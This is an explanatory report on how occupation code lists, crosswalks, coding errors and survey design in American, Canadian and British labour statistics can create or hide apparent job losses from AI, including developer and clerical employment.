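Payroll records avoid the vague answers of a household survey, but someone still has to decide which workers are developers. ADP Research's *The rise—and fall—of the software developer* (2024) used the records of 6,500 American companies that had employed more than 75,000 developers. Its index of developer employment rose from January 2018 to November 2019 and then declined. ChatGPT cannot have started the decline, because it was released three years later. The sharpest drop, of 4.6 points, came in January 2022, and by January 2024 these companies had fewer developers than six years earlier.

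This contradicts the official counts, which show the number of developers growing over most of that period. The companies in the index may not have been typical. The way ADP identified developers could also have lowered the index. ADP searched for known job titles and occupation codes, then required any title that occurred fewer than 2,500 times to contain the word "software" or "developer". If a company renamed its software engineers "platform engineers", and the new title was rare, they would have dropped out of the index while doing the same work.

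A newer index from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which also uses ADP's records, tracks developers by age in firms that stay in the sample for five years. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* weights the index's age groups by size and finds that total developer employment has risen 4.4% since October 2022, despite a steep fall among the youngest. That is about 1.4% a year over roughly three years, close to the 1% Crane and Soto found for coders.

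## When the code list changes: American, Canadian and British experience

The CPS series for software developers stops in 2019 because the survey adopted a new occupation list in 2020. Anyone who wants a longer series has to convert the old counts with a crosswalk, which can create or hide a decline even if every worker keeps the same job and describes it in the same words.

### How a crosswalk works

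If an occupation gets a new number but keeps its boundaries, the researcher copies the old count across. If the new list merges two occupations, the researcher adds their counts, which is accurate but loses the distinction between them. Splits are harder because the old code does not show which workers belong in which part. *Measuring Occupation* (Smith, Crovitz and Walsh, 1988) gives the example of a plumber coded 522 on the 1970 American census list. On the 1980 list he would probably be coded 585, but he could also fall under any of three other codes.

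A crosswalk deals with all these cases through one formula:

new count of j = Σ wᵢⱼ × (old count of i)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of workers in old occupation i who belong in new occupation j. It is 1 when all of i goes to j. When an old occupation is split between new ones, its weights are fractions that add up to 1.

Statisticians estimate these fractions by double coding, which means coding a sample of job descriptions under both lists. The Census Bureau did this on a large scale for the 1970 and 1980 lists and published tables of the results. Smith and colleagues used those tables to check their own double coding for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes. One coder had applied the 1970 list and two others the 1980 list, working separately. The researchers then checked every pair of codes missing from the bureau's tables. They accepted nine new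 pairs as genuine and corrected the rest, where coders had, for instance, confused locomotive engineers with mechanical engineers, and chemists with pharmacists. Without a check like this, double coding mixes the effect of the new list with ordinary disagreement between coders.

The weights also have sampling error, which is large for small occupations. If the sample contains 100 people with an old code, and 30 of them belong in a particular new occupation, the estimated weight is 30%, but the true share could easily be from 21% to 39%. For an old occupation of 100,000 workers, that range spans 18,000 people.

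### Why weights go out of date

Even perfectly measured weights can mislead if the parts of an occupation grow at different rates. Suppose an old list has a single category for insurance clerks, with 150,000 workers every year. Some process forms and the rest answer customers' questions. Software takes over the forms, so the number of processing clerks falls by 3,000 a year while that of enquiry clerks rises by 3,000. In 2020 a new list separates the two jobs. The table shows the number of processing clerks, in thousands.

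| | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2020, new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 90 | 75 | 63 | 60 |
| Converted with weights from a 2010 sample (60%) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Converted with weights from a 2020 sample (40%) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All clerks assigned to the larger part in 2010 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 60 |

The true number of processing clerks falls by 33%, spread over ten years. With the 2010 weights, the estimated number stays flat for nine years and then drops by a third at once. With the 2020 weights, it never falls. A fixed weight makes each part of the old category grow at exactly the same rate as the whole, so the crosswalk cannot show one part shrinking while the other grows, which is the pattern that someone studying AI would most want to find.

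The last row shows a shortcut for individual records. A researcher cannot assign 60% of a person's record to one occupation, so they may instead assign everyone with the old code to its most common successor. In this example, the shortcut turns the decline into a one-year fall of 60%.

Double coding at both dates would help, because the researcher could then change the weight gradually from 60% to 40%. A better solution is to recode the jobs from what people originally wrote or said. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, did this when it applied a newer list to old answers, and converted the old codes only where it could not find the respondents' own words.

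Researchers can even use the original forms to recover distinctions that an old list never made. IPUMS's *Coding for Occupation, Industry, and Class of Worker in the 1910 PUMS* describes how researchers coded a sample of the 1910 census to both the 1910 and the 1980 lists. The 1910 list had a single code for servants, whether they worked in private homes or elsewhere. The researchers could still separate some of them for the 1980 list because the forms showed who lived in a hotel.

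### One census, two lists

The U.S. Census Bureau's historical tables give two counts of the 1960 workforce by occupation, one using the code list in use that year and one using the 1970 list. The workers are the same, so any difference between the two counts comes from the coding. The counts below are in thousands. The last two columns show each occupation's apparent growth from 1960 to 1970, calculated from each 1960 count.

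| | 1960 count, 1960 list | 1960 count, 1970 list | Growth to 1970, mixing lists | Growth to 1970, same list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping and receiving clerks | 295 | 325 | 45% | 31% |
| Vehicle dispatchers and starters | 59 | 48 | 3% | 27% |
| Bank tellers | 131 | 135 | 94% | 88% |
| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | 2,313 | 2,316 | 69% | 69% |
| Telephone operators | 372 | 372 | 13% | 13% |

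Someone who mixed the lists would conclude that the number of dispatchers barely grew in the 1960s, although it actually rose by more than a quarter. The same mistake would exaggerate the growth in shipping clerks by almost half.

The secretarial group's total hardly changes, partly because the group is so large. The 1970 list added 30,000 workers to the shipping clerks, which raised that occupation's total by 10%. The same number would have raised the secretarial total by only 1.3%. The new list may still have moved similar numbers of people into and out of the secretarial group, but it makes almost no difference to the trend in the total.

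### Codes that stay the same for a century

Researchers who need more than two censuses often use harmonised codes, which put many years of data on one list. *Harmonizing the 2010 and 2002 Census Occupation Coding Schemes* (Williams and Flood, 2020) explains that the IPUMS code OCC1950 applies the 1950 list to records going back as far as 1850. A later code, OCC1990, covers 1950 to 2000. IPUMS's OCC2010, which Crane and Soto used to count coders, puts data from 1950 onward on the Census Bureau's 2010 list.

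The choice of occupation code list affects how many times the data must be converted. Backman, writing for IPUMS about a survey of how Americans spent their time from 2003 to 2024, explains that with a list from the middle of the period, codes from before and after it each need converting only once.

Harmonised codes are more consistent over time but less detailed. IPUMS built its 1990-based codes from Census Bureau papers that double-coded occupations, and IPUMS's *2010 Census Occupation Coding Scheme* notes that IPUMS combined some categories for comparability over time. Merging codes in recent data can also remove detail from older data. From 2012, the public census files combine some occupations that previously had separate codes. According to Florida State University's *Coding NPB Scores from IPUMS Data*, OCC2010 combines them in the earlier years too, so that the categories match.

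A fixed list also has no categories for work that appeared after its date. The 1950 list has none for computer programmers, so OCC1950 puts them in another category. OCC1950 is a sensible choice for following farm labourers or telephone operators over a century, but not for studying software jobs.

### New work appears late

When an official list adds an occupation, the first count can make old work look new. Data scientists, for example, had no entry of their own until 2018. Suppose a leftover category for mathematical workers grew from 10,000 people to 40,000 over several years, entirely because firms were hiring data scientists. When the new list separates them, 30,000 data scientists appear in the statistics for the first time and the leftover category shrinks by 75%. Neither change reflects hiring or job losses in that year. The hiring happened earlier and was counted in a category few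 people would think to check.

OCC2010 still has no separate category for data scientists. In Crane and Soto's table of occupations, the leftover category for mathematical workers held 0.233% of employment in 2022, or roughly 365,000 people. That is not far below the number of programmers, and many of these workers are probably data scientists.

This delay can make AI look more destructive to jobs than it is. The occupations that AI shrinks already have codes, while many of the jobs it creates do not. If an insurer replaces fifty claims clerks with software and hires twenty people to check the software's decisions, the count of clerks falls by fifty. The twenty checkers may be split among auditors, customer service staff and "All Other" categories, where nobody will connect them with AI. The earliest American list that could give them a code is due in 2028.

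Britain is on a similar timetable. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) plans to revise its list between autumn 2026 and spring 2029. ONS (2026) reports that 111 individuals and organisations responded to its consultation. They asked for more detail on AI and other fast-changing fields, but also for continuity, so that they could follow occupations over time. The agency acknowledges that a new list makes such comparisons harder, and that it will have to work out how the old and new lists align before users can analyse trends.

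It also proposes combining occupations whose numbers have fallen significantly, which is reasonable for a survey with a limited sample. But an occupation that AI had largely displaced would be an obvious candidate for merging, and could lose its separate count just when researchers wanted to know how far its numbers had fallen.

### Exposure scores on the wrong list

A change in the code list affects AI exposure scores as well as counts of workers. Scores based on the 2010 list have to be converted before they can be combined with employment data that uses the 2018 list. Researchers usually average the scores of occupations that the new list merges.

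Suppose 20,000 data-entry clerks score 0.9 out of 1 for AI exposure and 80,000 enquiry clerks score 0.3. If a new code list merges them, the combined occupation scores 0.6 using a simple average but 0.42 using an average weighted by employment. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as highly exposed would include all 100,000 workers under the simple average and none under the weighted one.

If AI halves the number of data-entry clerks, the merged occupation shrinks by 10%. The researcher sees a modest decline in an occupation with a middling score, although a very exposed occupation has lost half its workers. Splitting an occupation causes a similar error if AI can do most of the work in one new occupation and little in the other, but both keep the old score. Either way, exposed and unexposed occupations look more alike than they are, which usually makes a real effect of AI harder to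 detect.

Crane and Soto faced a version of this problem because O*NET's occupations are more detailed than those in the CPS. They averaged the programming scores within each CPS occupation. The combined category of web developers and computer scientists accounts for a third of all their coders, about 1.9 million people. A score 0.03 points lower would have put the category below their cutoff and removed all of these people from the study.

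### Canada: one list back to 1987

Statistics Canada's *The 2023 Revisions of the Labour Force Survey (LFS)* (2023) describes how the agency moved its monthly household survey from the 2016 version of the Canadian occupation list to the 2021 version and revised its occupation tables back to their start in 1987. The revised tables therefore have no jump in the year of the change.

The revision shows how large that jump would have been. These are the biggest differences between the old and new figures for 2022:

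| | Change in 2022 employment | |
|---|---|---|
| Trades, transport and equipment operators | +222,000 | +8.2% |
| Business, finance and administration | −93,000 | −2.8% |
| Natural and applied sciences | −71,000 | −3.9% |
| Sales and service | +59,000 | +1.4% |

Most of this came from a few decisions about how to classify jobs. The old list classified mail and message distribution as office work. The new one moved most of it, along with its supervisors, to trades and transport, and put postal counter staff in sales and service. It also moved transport controllers from the sciences to trades and transport.

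The four changes add up to +117,000 rather than zero because the agency also improved how it fills in missing answers, which raised its estimate of total employment in this period by about 120,000. The changes in the table are therefore not all due to the new list.

The revised figures came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Anyone who compared an old figure for 2022 with a revised one for 2023 would have found 93,000 office workers missing, in one of the groups where people expected AI to have its first effects. Combining detailed occupations into broad groups would not have helped, because the postal workers had moved from one broad group to another.

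Revising the whole series removes the jump but cannot add detail that the old answers lack. When a conversion splits an old occupation in fixed proportions, the resulting occupations will still seem to have grown at the same rate before the change, as the insurance clerks did.

### Britain: a lost detail in the coding

In Britain, ONS moved its household surveys from the 2010 list to the 2020 list in January 2021. Interviewers code answers using an index of about 30,000 job titles, according to Helme (2023) in *LFS & APS User Update*. Each entry has a job title, sometimes an industry, and sometimes a further detail under the heading "additional information". The new system mishandled the additional information, which caused an error in the survey itself.

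ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data in Office for National Statistics social surveys* gives the example of two index entries for "accountant, financial, coal mine", one of which adds the word "qualified". The two entries lead to different parts of the list. If the system ignores "qualified", it cannot distinguish a qualified accountant from an unqualified one, however carefully the respondent has answered.

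ONS announced the problem on 18 July 2022, a year and a half after the code list changed. It estimated at the time that the overall impact would be small, and urged caution only with figures for detailed occupations. In September it published a fuller assessment. Its statisticians had searched the index for entries that differed only in their additional information but led to different codes. They had also compared the codes of people who answered the survey both just before and just after the list changed.

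ONS rated 209 of the 412 detailed occupations as potentially high impact, 90 as moderate and 113 as low. An occupation was high impact if more than half of its cases depended on the mishandled information, even if the system had miscoded fewer of them. ONS expected that the system had put most of the affected people in a similar occupation within the same major group. So it predicted that correcting the error would change the nine major groups very little, from −0.2% for associate professionals to +0.3% for professionals.

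The error delayed the Migration Advisory Committee's review of which occupations were short of workers. The government had asked for the review because employers could sponsor migrants for those jobs at 80% of the usual pay. According to Civil Service World's *Home Office delays job market review over data hiccup*, the committee's chair replied that it could "not have any confidence in this data". He also thought the alternative, the 2010 list, was problematic after the changes brought by the pandemic.

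### What the correction changed

The ONS released the corrected survey data on 11 July 2023, after postponing the release twice for more checks (ONS, 2023). The changes were far bigger than the ONS had predicted. Wilson, Bosworth and colleagues had used the faulty data to project British employment. In *The Skills Imperative 2035* (2024), they ran their model again with the corrected data. The table compares their two estimates of the number of jobs in 2021, in thousands.

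| | Original | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Major groups** | | | |
| Managers, directors and senior officials | 3,412 | 3,662 | +7.3% |
| Associate professionals | 4,836 | 4,535 | −6.2% |
| Administrative and secretarial | 3,827 | 3,604 | −5.8% |
| **Detailed occupations** | | | |
| Retail cashiers and check-out operators | 363 | 151 | −58% |
| Sales and retail assistants | 1,031 | 1,230 | +19% |
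| Higher-level teaching assistants | 296 | 42 | −86% |
| Teaching assistants | 108 | 332 | +207% |
| IT business analysts, architects and systems designers | 262 | 142 | −46% |
| Data analysts | 63 | 121 | +91% |

The total stayed at 35.1 million jobs. Survey estimates for detailed occupations are always rough, but sampling error cannot explain these differences because both columns are based largely on the same people's answers.

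Many workers had been coded to the wrong one of two neighbouring occupations. The correction lowered the count of cashiers by 211,000 and raised the count of retail assistants by 199,000, so the combined total fell by less than 1%. But anyone who compared the original count of cashiers with a later, correct one would have seen a fall of more than half, and might well have attributed it to self-service tills.

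ONS had expected moves between major groups to be rare, and teaching assistants help to explain why its prediction was too low. Kernohan notes in *HESA changes its SOCs* that the 2020 list was the first to recognise the professional practice of higher-level teaching assistants. It put them among the associate professionals, while ordinary teaching assistants stayed in the caring and leisure group. When the correction moved about a quarter of a million people out of the higher-level occupation, most of them probably changed major group.

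The ONS prediction also relied on people who had been in the same job for at least a year, and included corrections only to the high-impact occupations. The actual correction went much further. ONS had rated secondary school teachers as low impact, yet their estimated number rose by 35%, from 377,000 to 507,000.

Some of these changes may be new errors. Wilson and colleagues describe how an automated program recoded the answers and passed uncertain cases to clerks. ONS warned that this recoding could introduce new breaks in the series. It compared the revised counts with the average for 2019 and 2020, before the change of list. The correction moved 43% of occupations closer to that average and 42% further from it. The pandemic and the new list had both changed the true numbers, so a move away doesn't prove a mistake, but a correction that worked well should probably have restored more of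 the old pattern.

The corrected data cover January 2021 to September 2022. The survey's ordinary coding worked properly again from October, so the coding method changed about two months before ChatGPT's release. Differences between British occupation data from before and after ChatGPT may reflect that change as well as any effect of AI.

Wilson and colleagues call the overall effect on their projections "fairly minimal". Bocock (2024), in *Revised employment and skills projections for The Skills Imperative 2035*, reports that the direction of change in employment share reversed for only one of 26 intermediate groups. That is reassuring for broad trends but less so for office work. The original projection had administrative occupations losing 38,000 jobs (1%) between 2021 and 2035, while the corrected one has them losing 167,000 (6%). The researchers used the same economic scenario for both.

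The 2021 British census avoided this error but had a smaller one. According to ONS's *Occupation*, the census tables counted doctors as science and engineering professionals instead of health professionals until ONS corrected the mistake in July 2023.

### When the software changes

Automated coding can cause similar breaks even when the code list stays the same. Human coders make many mistakes, but different coders make different ones, so many cancel out. Smith and colleagues found that corrections to occupation codes in the General Social Survey moved people up in occupational prestige about as often as down. A program makes the same mistake with every similar answer, as the British system did for 21 months.

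Agencies also update their coding programs, and the counts can jump when they do. Suppose 20,000 people describe themselves as "claims specialists". If the old program codes 30% of them as claims adjusters and the new one codes 60%, the count of adjusters rises by 6,000 in the month of the switch. Changing the confidence score required for automatic coding could have a similar effect, because clerks would then code a different set of answers.

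New technology makes such mistakes more likely because it changes how people describe their work. Smith and colleagues found that coders sometimes classified order clerks and word processors as computer operators because these workers mentioned using a computer. Coders could likewise put a claims clerk who says she "works with AI" in a software occupation, and a coding program that had learned the same wrong association would misclassify every clerk who used the phrase.

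Software does have the big advantage of being able to recode years of old data cheaply. Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements, changed its method of assigning British occupation codes in April 2025. Lightcast's *Changes to UK SOC 2020 classification on UK job postings and profiles* explains that it applied the new method to all its past advertisements to keep the series consistent. The company also warned customers to expect shifts between occupations and suggested they might want to rerun their analyses. Two researchers who downloaded data for the same years, one in March 2025 and the other in May, could therefore find different trends in the same occupation, even though the official list had not changed.

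## What people say they do: occupation answers in the American household survey

An occupation count in the CPS depends on a few words that somebody says to an interviewer, even when the code list is stable and the software is sound. Interviewers ask four open-ended questions about each worker's industry and occupation and write down the answers as close to word for word as they can. Cantor and Esposito (1992), in *Evaluating Interviewer Style for Collecting Industry and Occupation Information*, found that occupation descriptions were about 13 words long.

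One word can change the occupation code a job receives. Cantor and Esposito played recordings of 33 CPS interviews to Census Bureau coders and compared the codes they assigned with the original ones. In one case a coder heard "school day care assistant", which suggested a teaching job. The interviewer had written "after school day care assistant", which suggested child care and led to a different code.

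The bureau put the reliability of its coding at 95%, but the test was generous. A coder passed by agreeing with at least one of two colleagues who had coded the same case. If any two coders agreed only 78% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, a coder would still match at least one of two colleagues about 95% of the time. In some social surveys, agreement between two coders is as low as 50%, according to Perales (2014), in *How wrong were we?*

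Nobody checked whether the majority's code was correct, and the bureau penalised coders who chose a different one. Cantor and Esposito found that this made coders wary of detail. Some complained that the question about duties did as much harm as good, because the duties often conflicted with the job title. A claims clerk who mentions that she approves small claims is harder to code than one who gives only her title. Yet the highest-skill rule depends on that kind of detail.

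A change in coding procedures can move many answers at once. The Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025) warns about the leftover category for office workers in the American Community Survey. After a planned change in procedures, this category took in answers that coders would previously have spread over several occupations. Its count rose in 2024, probably without any real change in jobs, so some of the named occupations must have lost workers in the statistics. The bureau has adjusted the procedures, but the problem lasted into the first months of the 2025 data, so the category may show a false decline later.

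### Checking answers with the employer

An early test of household answers took place in Philadelphia in 1938. Wood's *The Statistical Adequacy of Employers' Occupational Records* describes how researchers asked more than 400 employers for the occupations of 4,516 workers from a household survey. The household and employer answers led to different codes for 35.5% of workers on a list of 233 occupations, and for 21.7% on a list of only nine broad groups.

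| Who answered for the household | Workers | Different code from the employer's |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | 648 | 30.6% |
| Husband or wife | 1,835 | 35.0% |
| Another relative | 1,426 | 37.1% |
| Somebody else | 86 | 51.2% |

(For another 521 workers, the records did not specify who had answered.)

Relatives did only slightly worse than the workers themselves. The comparison is rough, because workers who were at home when the interviewer called may have had different kinds of jobs from those who were out. Most of the disagreement would probably have remained if all the workers had answered for themselves.

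Families and employers often disagreed about bookkeepers, secretaries, typists and accountants, but seldom about bus drivers, lift operators or waiters. The office occupations that interest researchers on AI were therefore already among the hardest to measure. Wood could explain only half of the differences. She attributed about 18% of them to workers or their families describing a job as more skilled than it was. In the later CPS comparison, 59.7% of detailed codes matched the employer's, which suggests that household answers had not become more accurate.

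Exaggeration also persists. Fisher and Houseworth (2013), in *Occupation inflation in the Current Population Survey*, found evidence that respondents report occupations with higher skills and pay than their own. If more claims clerks did this, the clerical count would fall.

### The redesign of 1994

Until 1994, CPS interviewers asked everyone the occupation questions again each month, and coders used only the latest answer. In a 1975 study that Cantor and Esposito cite, 32% of workers had a different detailed occupation code from one month to the next. When interviewers asked directly, only about 2.5% reported a change. An analysis of the recorded answers attributed about 70% of the code changes to wording, coding and similar causes. The other 30% would be nearly 10% of workers, about four times the share who reported a change.

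Even a small error rate can make many workers appear to change occupation when they haven't. Suppose that coders misclassify 5% of workers each month, independently of the month before, and that nobody changes occupation. The chance that a worker is coded correctly in both months is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Nearly all the other 9.75% will appear to have switched, because few will get the same wrong code twice. If 3% of workers really do change occupation, the data will show about 12.5% switching, and three-quarters of those switches will be false.

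Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb describe the remedy in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*. Interviewers began using laptops that could display the previous month's answers. After the first interview, they now ask only whether the person's employer, occupation and usual duties are still the same. If so, the old occupation code carries forward, which is called dependent coding. If not, the interviewer asks the full questions again and coders classify the job again.

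*Confused about Careers?* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025) finds that recorded month-to-month occupation switching fell by more than 80% after the CPS was redesigned. Households answer the survey for four months, leave for eight and return for four more. When they return for the fifth interview, coders still assign their occupations without using earlier answers. The share of workers recorded as changing detailed occupation between the fourth and fifth interviews stayed at about 40% from 1987 to 2002, both before and after the redesign. The sudden fall in monthly switching therefore came from the new questions, not from more workers staying in their occupations.

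Similarly, Perales found that recorded changes of occupation in the British Household Panel Survey fell sharply in 2006, when interviewers began showing people their previous answers. After that, the recorded changes also had more plausible effects on pay and job satisfaction, which suggests that more of them were real.

Dependent coding doesn't correct a mistake in the first interview. If a coder misclassifies a claims clerk as a customer service representative in January, the clerk will probably keep that code until April. Dependent coding can also delay the recording of gradual changes in a job. If software takes over a little more of a clerk's work each month, she may say in each interview that her duties are unchanged, and receive a new code only when she returns to the sample after eight months. Analysts who link the interviews before and after that gap would see a sudden change of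 occupation, even though her work had changed gradually.

### How many switches are real

Researchers can measure a year's occupation switching in the CPS by linking a person's codes from interviews a year apart. They can also use the March survey, in which interviewers ask about the longest job of the previous year as well. The March answers have used dependent coding since 1970. In *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey*, vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2022) found that between 2% and 5% of workers had changed occupation in 2018 according to the March answers, and between 23% and 45% according to the linked codes. Switching had been falling since the 1990s in the March answers but rising in the linked codes.

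Neither measure is correct, because people forget changes and coders record changes that didn't happen. Vom Lehn and colleagues estimated the errors in each measure using both answers for the same people and their labour market outcomes. They assumed that, once other characteristics are taken into account, a mistake in one measure does not make a mistake in the other more likely. They estimated that the true rate of switching was 2 to 3 percentage points, or 60–70%, higher than the recalled rate, and that it had been falling. They also found that the error in linked codes was large and growing.

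Speer (2016), in *How bad is occupational coding error?*, estimated that uncorrected data overstate occupational mobility by about 90%. The overstatement was still 75% when he measured changes in an occupation's tasks instead of its code, so the errors are not limited to confusion between similar jobs. He also found that coding error shrinks the estimated effects of tasks by 15–20%. AI exposure scores also depend on occupation codes, so studies that use them with uncorrected codes probably understate the effects of exposure too.

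Speer's 90% figure depends on which occupation changes he counted as false. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues object that he accepted as real every occupation change among people who changed employer, and rejected nearly all changes among people who had not. Some clerks do become adjusters at the same firm, and some who move to another insurer keep doing the same work but are recorded under a different code.

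Their own method estimates the chance of each particular mistake, so that it can correct any group of workers. It has four steps:

1. Take the CPS before the redesign, when coders classified everyone afresh, and count the apparent moves between each pair of occupations from one month to the next.
2. Take the CPS after the redesign and subtract the moves of people who reported a new employer or new duties. Coders still classified these people afresh.
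3. The remaining moves belong to people who stayed in the same job with the same duties, so every change of code among them is an error.
4. Those people had two chances of being miscoded, once in each month. If P is the table of probabilities for one coding, the table of their apparent moves is P multiplied by itself. Taking its square root gives P.

If two occupations are the same size and coders misplace 10% of each one's workers in the other, a worker who stays in the same occupation will appear to switch with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A researcher who observes that 18% switching rate can work back to the 10% error rate.

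The table gives some of the results for broad groups, which combine the CPS with another household survey that went through a similar redesign.

| True group | Coded correctly | Most common mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 93.3% | Managers 2.2% |
| Sales | 91.1% | Managers 3.6%, administrative support 2.0% |
| Administrative support | 90.6% | Managers 3.5%, sales 1.5% |
| Managers | 86.1% | Administrative support 4.3%, sales 3.2% |
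| Technicians | 84.3% | Professionals 5.5%, administrative support 2.9% |
| Labourers | 79.0% | Machine operators 5.0%, administrative support 3.4% |

About one worker in ten has the wrong code even at this level, so roughly one in five who stay in the same occupation would appear to switch. For detailed occupations, the correction cuts the annual switching rate in the 1980s from about 45% to 22%. The raw rate is about twice the corrected one, which is close to Speer's result.

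An independent check supports these estimates. Before 1994, many workers seemed to leave an occupation for a month and then return to it. These brief moves were most common between the occupations that coders most often confuse, as they would be if the moves were coding errors. The two patterns matched closely even for detailed occupations.

The corrected rate of 22% is still more than three times the rate found by vom Lehn and colleagues, whose results imply that about 5% to 7% of workers changed occupation each year on average. Their results cover a generally later period, when switching was falling, and leave out government workers, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. One possibility is that people interviewed twice, a month apart, describe their jobs in the same words and receive the same wrong code both times. Step 3 would then miss the error, and the corrected rate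 would be too high.

Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues also assume that error rates stay the same over time. They found similar rates in the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, but the assumption looks weaker for later years. In *The Rise in Occupational Coding Mismatches and Occupational Mobility, 1991–2020* (2025), Andrew Taeho Kim and ChangHwan Kim document a rise in coding mismatches, and vom Lehn and colleagues also found that the error worsened. A correction based on 1994 data may therefore remove too little error from recent data.

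### Why random error hides a decline

Random coding errors make some workers appear to change occupations when they haven't, but they usually make a real decline in an occupation look smaller. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and loses half of them. Before and after the loss, coders assign 10% of its workers to other occupations and mistakenly add 20,000 people from occupations that are not shrinking. The measured count then falls from 110,000 to 65,000, a drop of 41% instead of 50%.

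| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True members | 100,000 | 50,000 | −50% |
| Members coded correctly | 90,000 | 45,000 | −50% |
| Outsiders coded in by mistake | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |
| Recorded total | 110,000 | 65,000 | −41% |

The outsiders cause the understatement, because the number of members whom coders place in other occupations falls in proportion to the true total. If the number of outsiders stays steady, the recorded percentage decline equals the true percentage decline multiplied by the share of recorded workers who really belonged to the occupation at the start, here 90,000 out of 110,000.

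Misclassification only slightly understates job losses in broad occupation groups. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues assume that the mistakes into and out of each group balance, which implies that about 9.4% of the people recorded in administrative support belong elsewhere. A true 20% fall in that group would appear as 18%. The understatement could be much larger for detailed occupations. If 40% of the workers recorded in an occupation belonged elsewhere, which is roughly the share of CPS codes that disagreed with the employer's, a true 50% fall would appear as 30%. That is probably close to a worst case, since employers make mistakes too.

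The outsiders' own occupations may also be growing. If the number of outsiders rose from 20,000 to 25,000 in the example, the recorded fall would be only 36%. This could easily happen with AI, because workers leaving a shrinking occupation may move into the ones that coders confuse with it.

All this assumes that the error rates are steady. A change of title, such as programmers calling themselves developers, can still exaggerate a decline.

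### Following people who lose their jobs

Dependent coding is least effective at preventing false occupation changes among people who lose their jobs, the group that matters most for measuring displacement. A claims clerk who keeps her job usually keeps her occupation code. If the insurer dismisses her and she finds the same work at another company, coders classify her job afresh because she has changed employers. They may code her as a customer service representative, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that AI had pushed her out of her occupation.

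In the raw data for the 1980s, nearly two-thirds of people who found work after unemployment had changed detailed occupation. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues' correction lowers that share to around 55%. For people who went straight from one employer to another, the share falls from about 60% to between 45% and 50%. Most of the changes recorded for these two groups were real, whereas about half of those recorded for workers who had been in the same job for more than a year were false. Discarding half of all recorded changes would therefore overcorrect the figures for displaced workers.

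When people really do change occupation, miscoding usually makes them appear to have left or entered the wrong one. This can distort estimates of how much worse off people are after losing a job. For example, a clerk who takes a job in a café but is coded as a restaurant manager seems to have moved up.

Some displaced workers drop out of the linked data. The CPS samples addresses, so a worker who moves house to take a new job is no longer there at the next interview.

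Such errors can reverse a conclusion about displaced workers. Ebenstein and colleagues had found that American workers exposed to foreign trade were more likely to change occupation, and that those who did lost 12–17% of their wages. In the 2020 version of their study, vom Lehn and colleagues revisited this work and corrected for false switches. They found that exposed workers were less likely to change occupation, and that those who did saw their wages rise. They doubted that trade caused the rise, and took the lower rate of switching as a sign that some workers might have become stuck in their jobs.

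Unemployment rates by occupation have a related weakness. IPUMS notes that the CPS classifies people without a job by their most recent occupation. If a dismissed claims clerk works in a shop for two months and then loses that job too, she counts as an unemployed shop worker. A school-leaver who would once have become a clerk but has never worked doesn't appear under any occupation.

Miscoding also makes the unemployment rates of different occupations look more alike. In the example above, suppose that at the start 12% of the occupation's true members were unemployed, compared with 4% of the outsiders. The occupation's recorded rate would be 10.5%, so the gap would appear to be 6.5 percentage points instead of 8.

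### Small samples and missing interviews

For most detailed occupations, sampling error is a bigger problem in any one month than miscoding. An occupation of 100,000 people has about forty respondents in the survey. If we treat them as a simple random sample, the count could easily be roughly 30% too high or too low by chance. Crane and Soto's list of coding occupations includes some much smaller ones. Statistical assistants, for example, were 0.011% of employment in 2022, or about 17,000 people, so the sample would include about seven of them.

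Averaging over a year narrows the margin of error only to about 17% either way. Interviewing forty people a month for a year gives 480 interviews, but because households are interviewed repeatedly, these come from only about 135 different people. A real fall of 10% in a year could therefore go unnoticed, and an occupation that had not changed could seem to lose a tenth of its workers.

Unemployment rates are even noisier. The 381,000 employed programmers in the 2025 data correspond to about 150 survey respondents in a typical month. If 6% of programmers were unemployed, the rate would depend on about ten respondents, and three more respondents out of work would raise it by nearly two percentage points.

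The CPS employment total can also be wrong, which is why Crane and Soto scaled their CPS figures to payroll totals. Suppose the CPS total grows by 0.3% in a year when payrolls grow by 1.2%, and the payroll figure is right. An occupation of a million workers that grew at the same rate as payrolls would then appear about 9,000 workers too small. Comparing occupations' shares of employment avoids this problem, as long as the survey misses the same proportion of workers in every occupation.

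The CPS also has no data for October 2025. Crane and Soto filled the gap by interpolating between September and November, which is a sensible way to keep a series going but can't show anything that happened only in October. The missing month also means that researchers can't link interviews to compare a worker's occupation in October 2025 with the same worker's occupation a month or a year earlier.

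HRreview's *Jobs data reliability questioned after ONS survey mistake* reports that about 1,200 telephone interviews for Britain's Labour Force Survey never took place between early May and mid-June 2026 because interviewers were assigned to the wrong survey. ONS planned to replace the missing answers with estimates. James Benford, its head of economic statistics, acknowledged that this would probably "artificially dampen" movements in the data.

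The survey was already recovering from a fall in response rates, which had led ONS to suspend some labour market estimates after problems emerged in 2023. Low response leaves fewer respondents in each occupation, and can bias the results if people who stop answering have fared differently at work from those who continue. ONS has since hired more interviewers and expected to collect as many responses in July 2026 as before the pandemic. That should make later figures less noisy, but comparisons with the years of low response will remain uncertain.

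## The 2025 fall in American clerical jobs

OEWS, the employer survey, covers far more workers than the CPS, so a fall in its counts is less likely to be sampling noise. On 15 May 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics published the estimates for May 2025. The release featured construction workers and did not mention AI, but journalists looked up 18 occupations that the Bureau had listed in 2024 as examples of jobs AI could affect. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% in a year, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, employment in the group fell by 1.6%, for the second year in a row, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*.

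Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* lists all 18. Their numbers in the table come from the Bureau's releases for May 2024 and May 2025.

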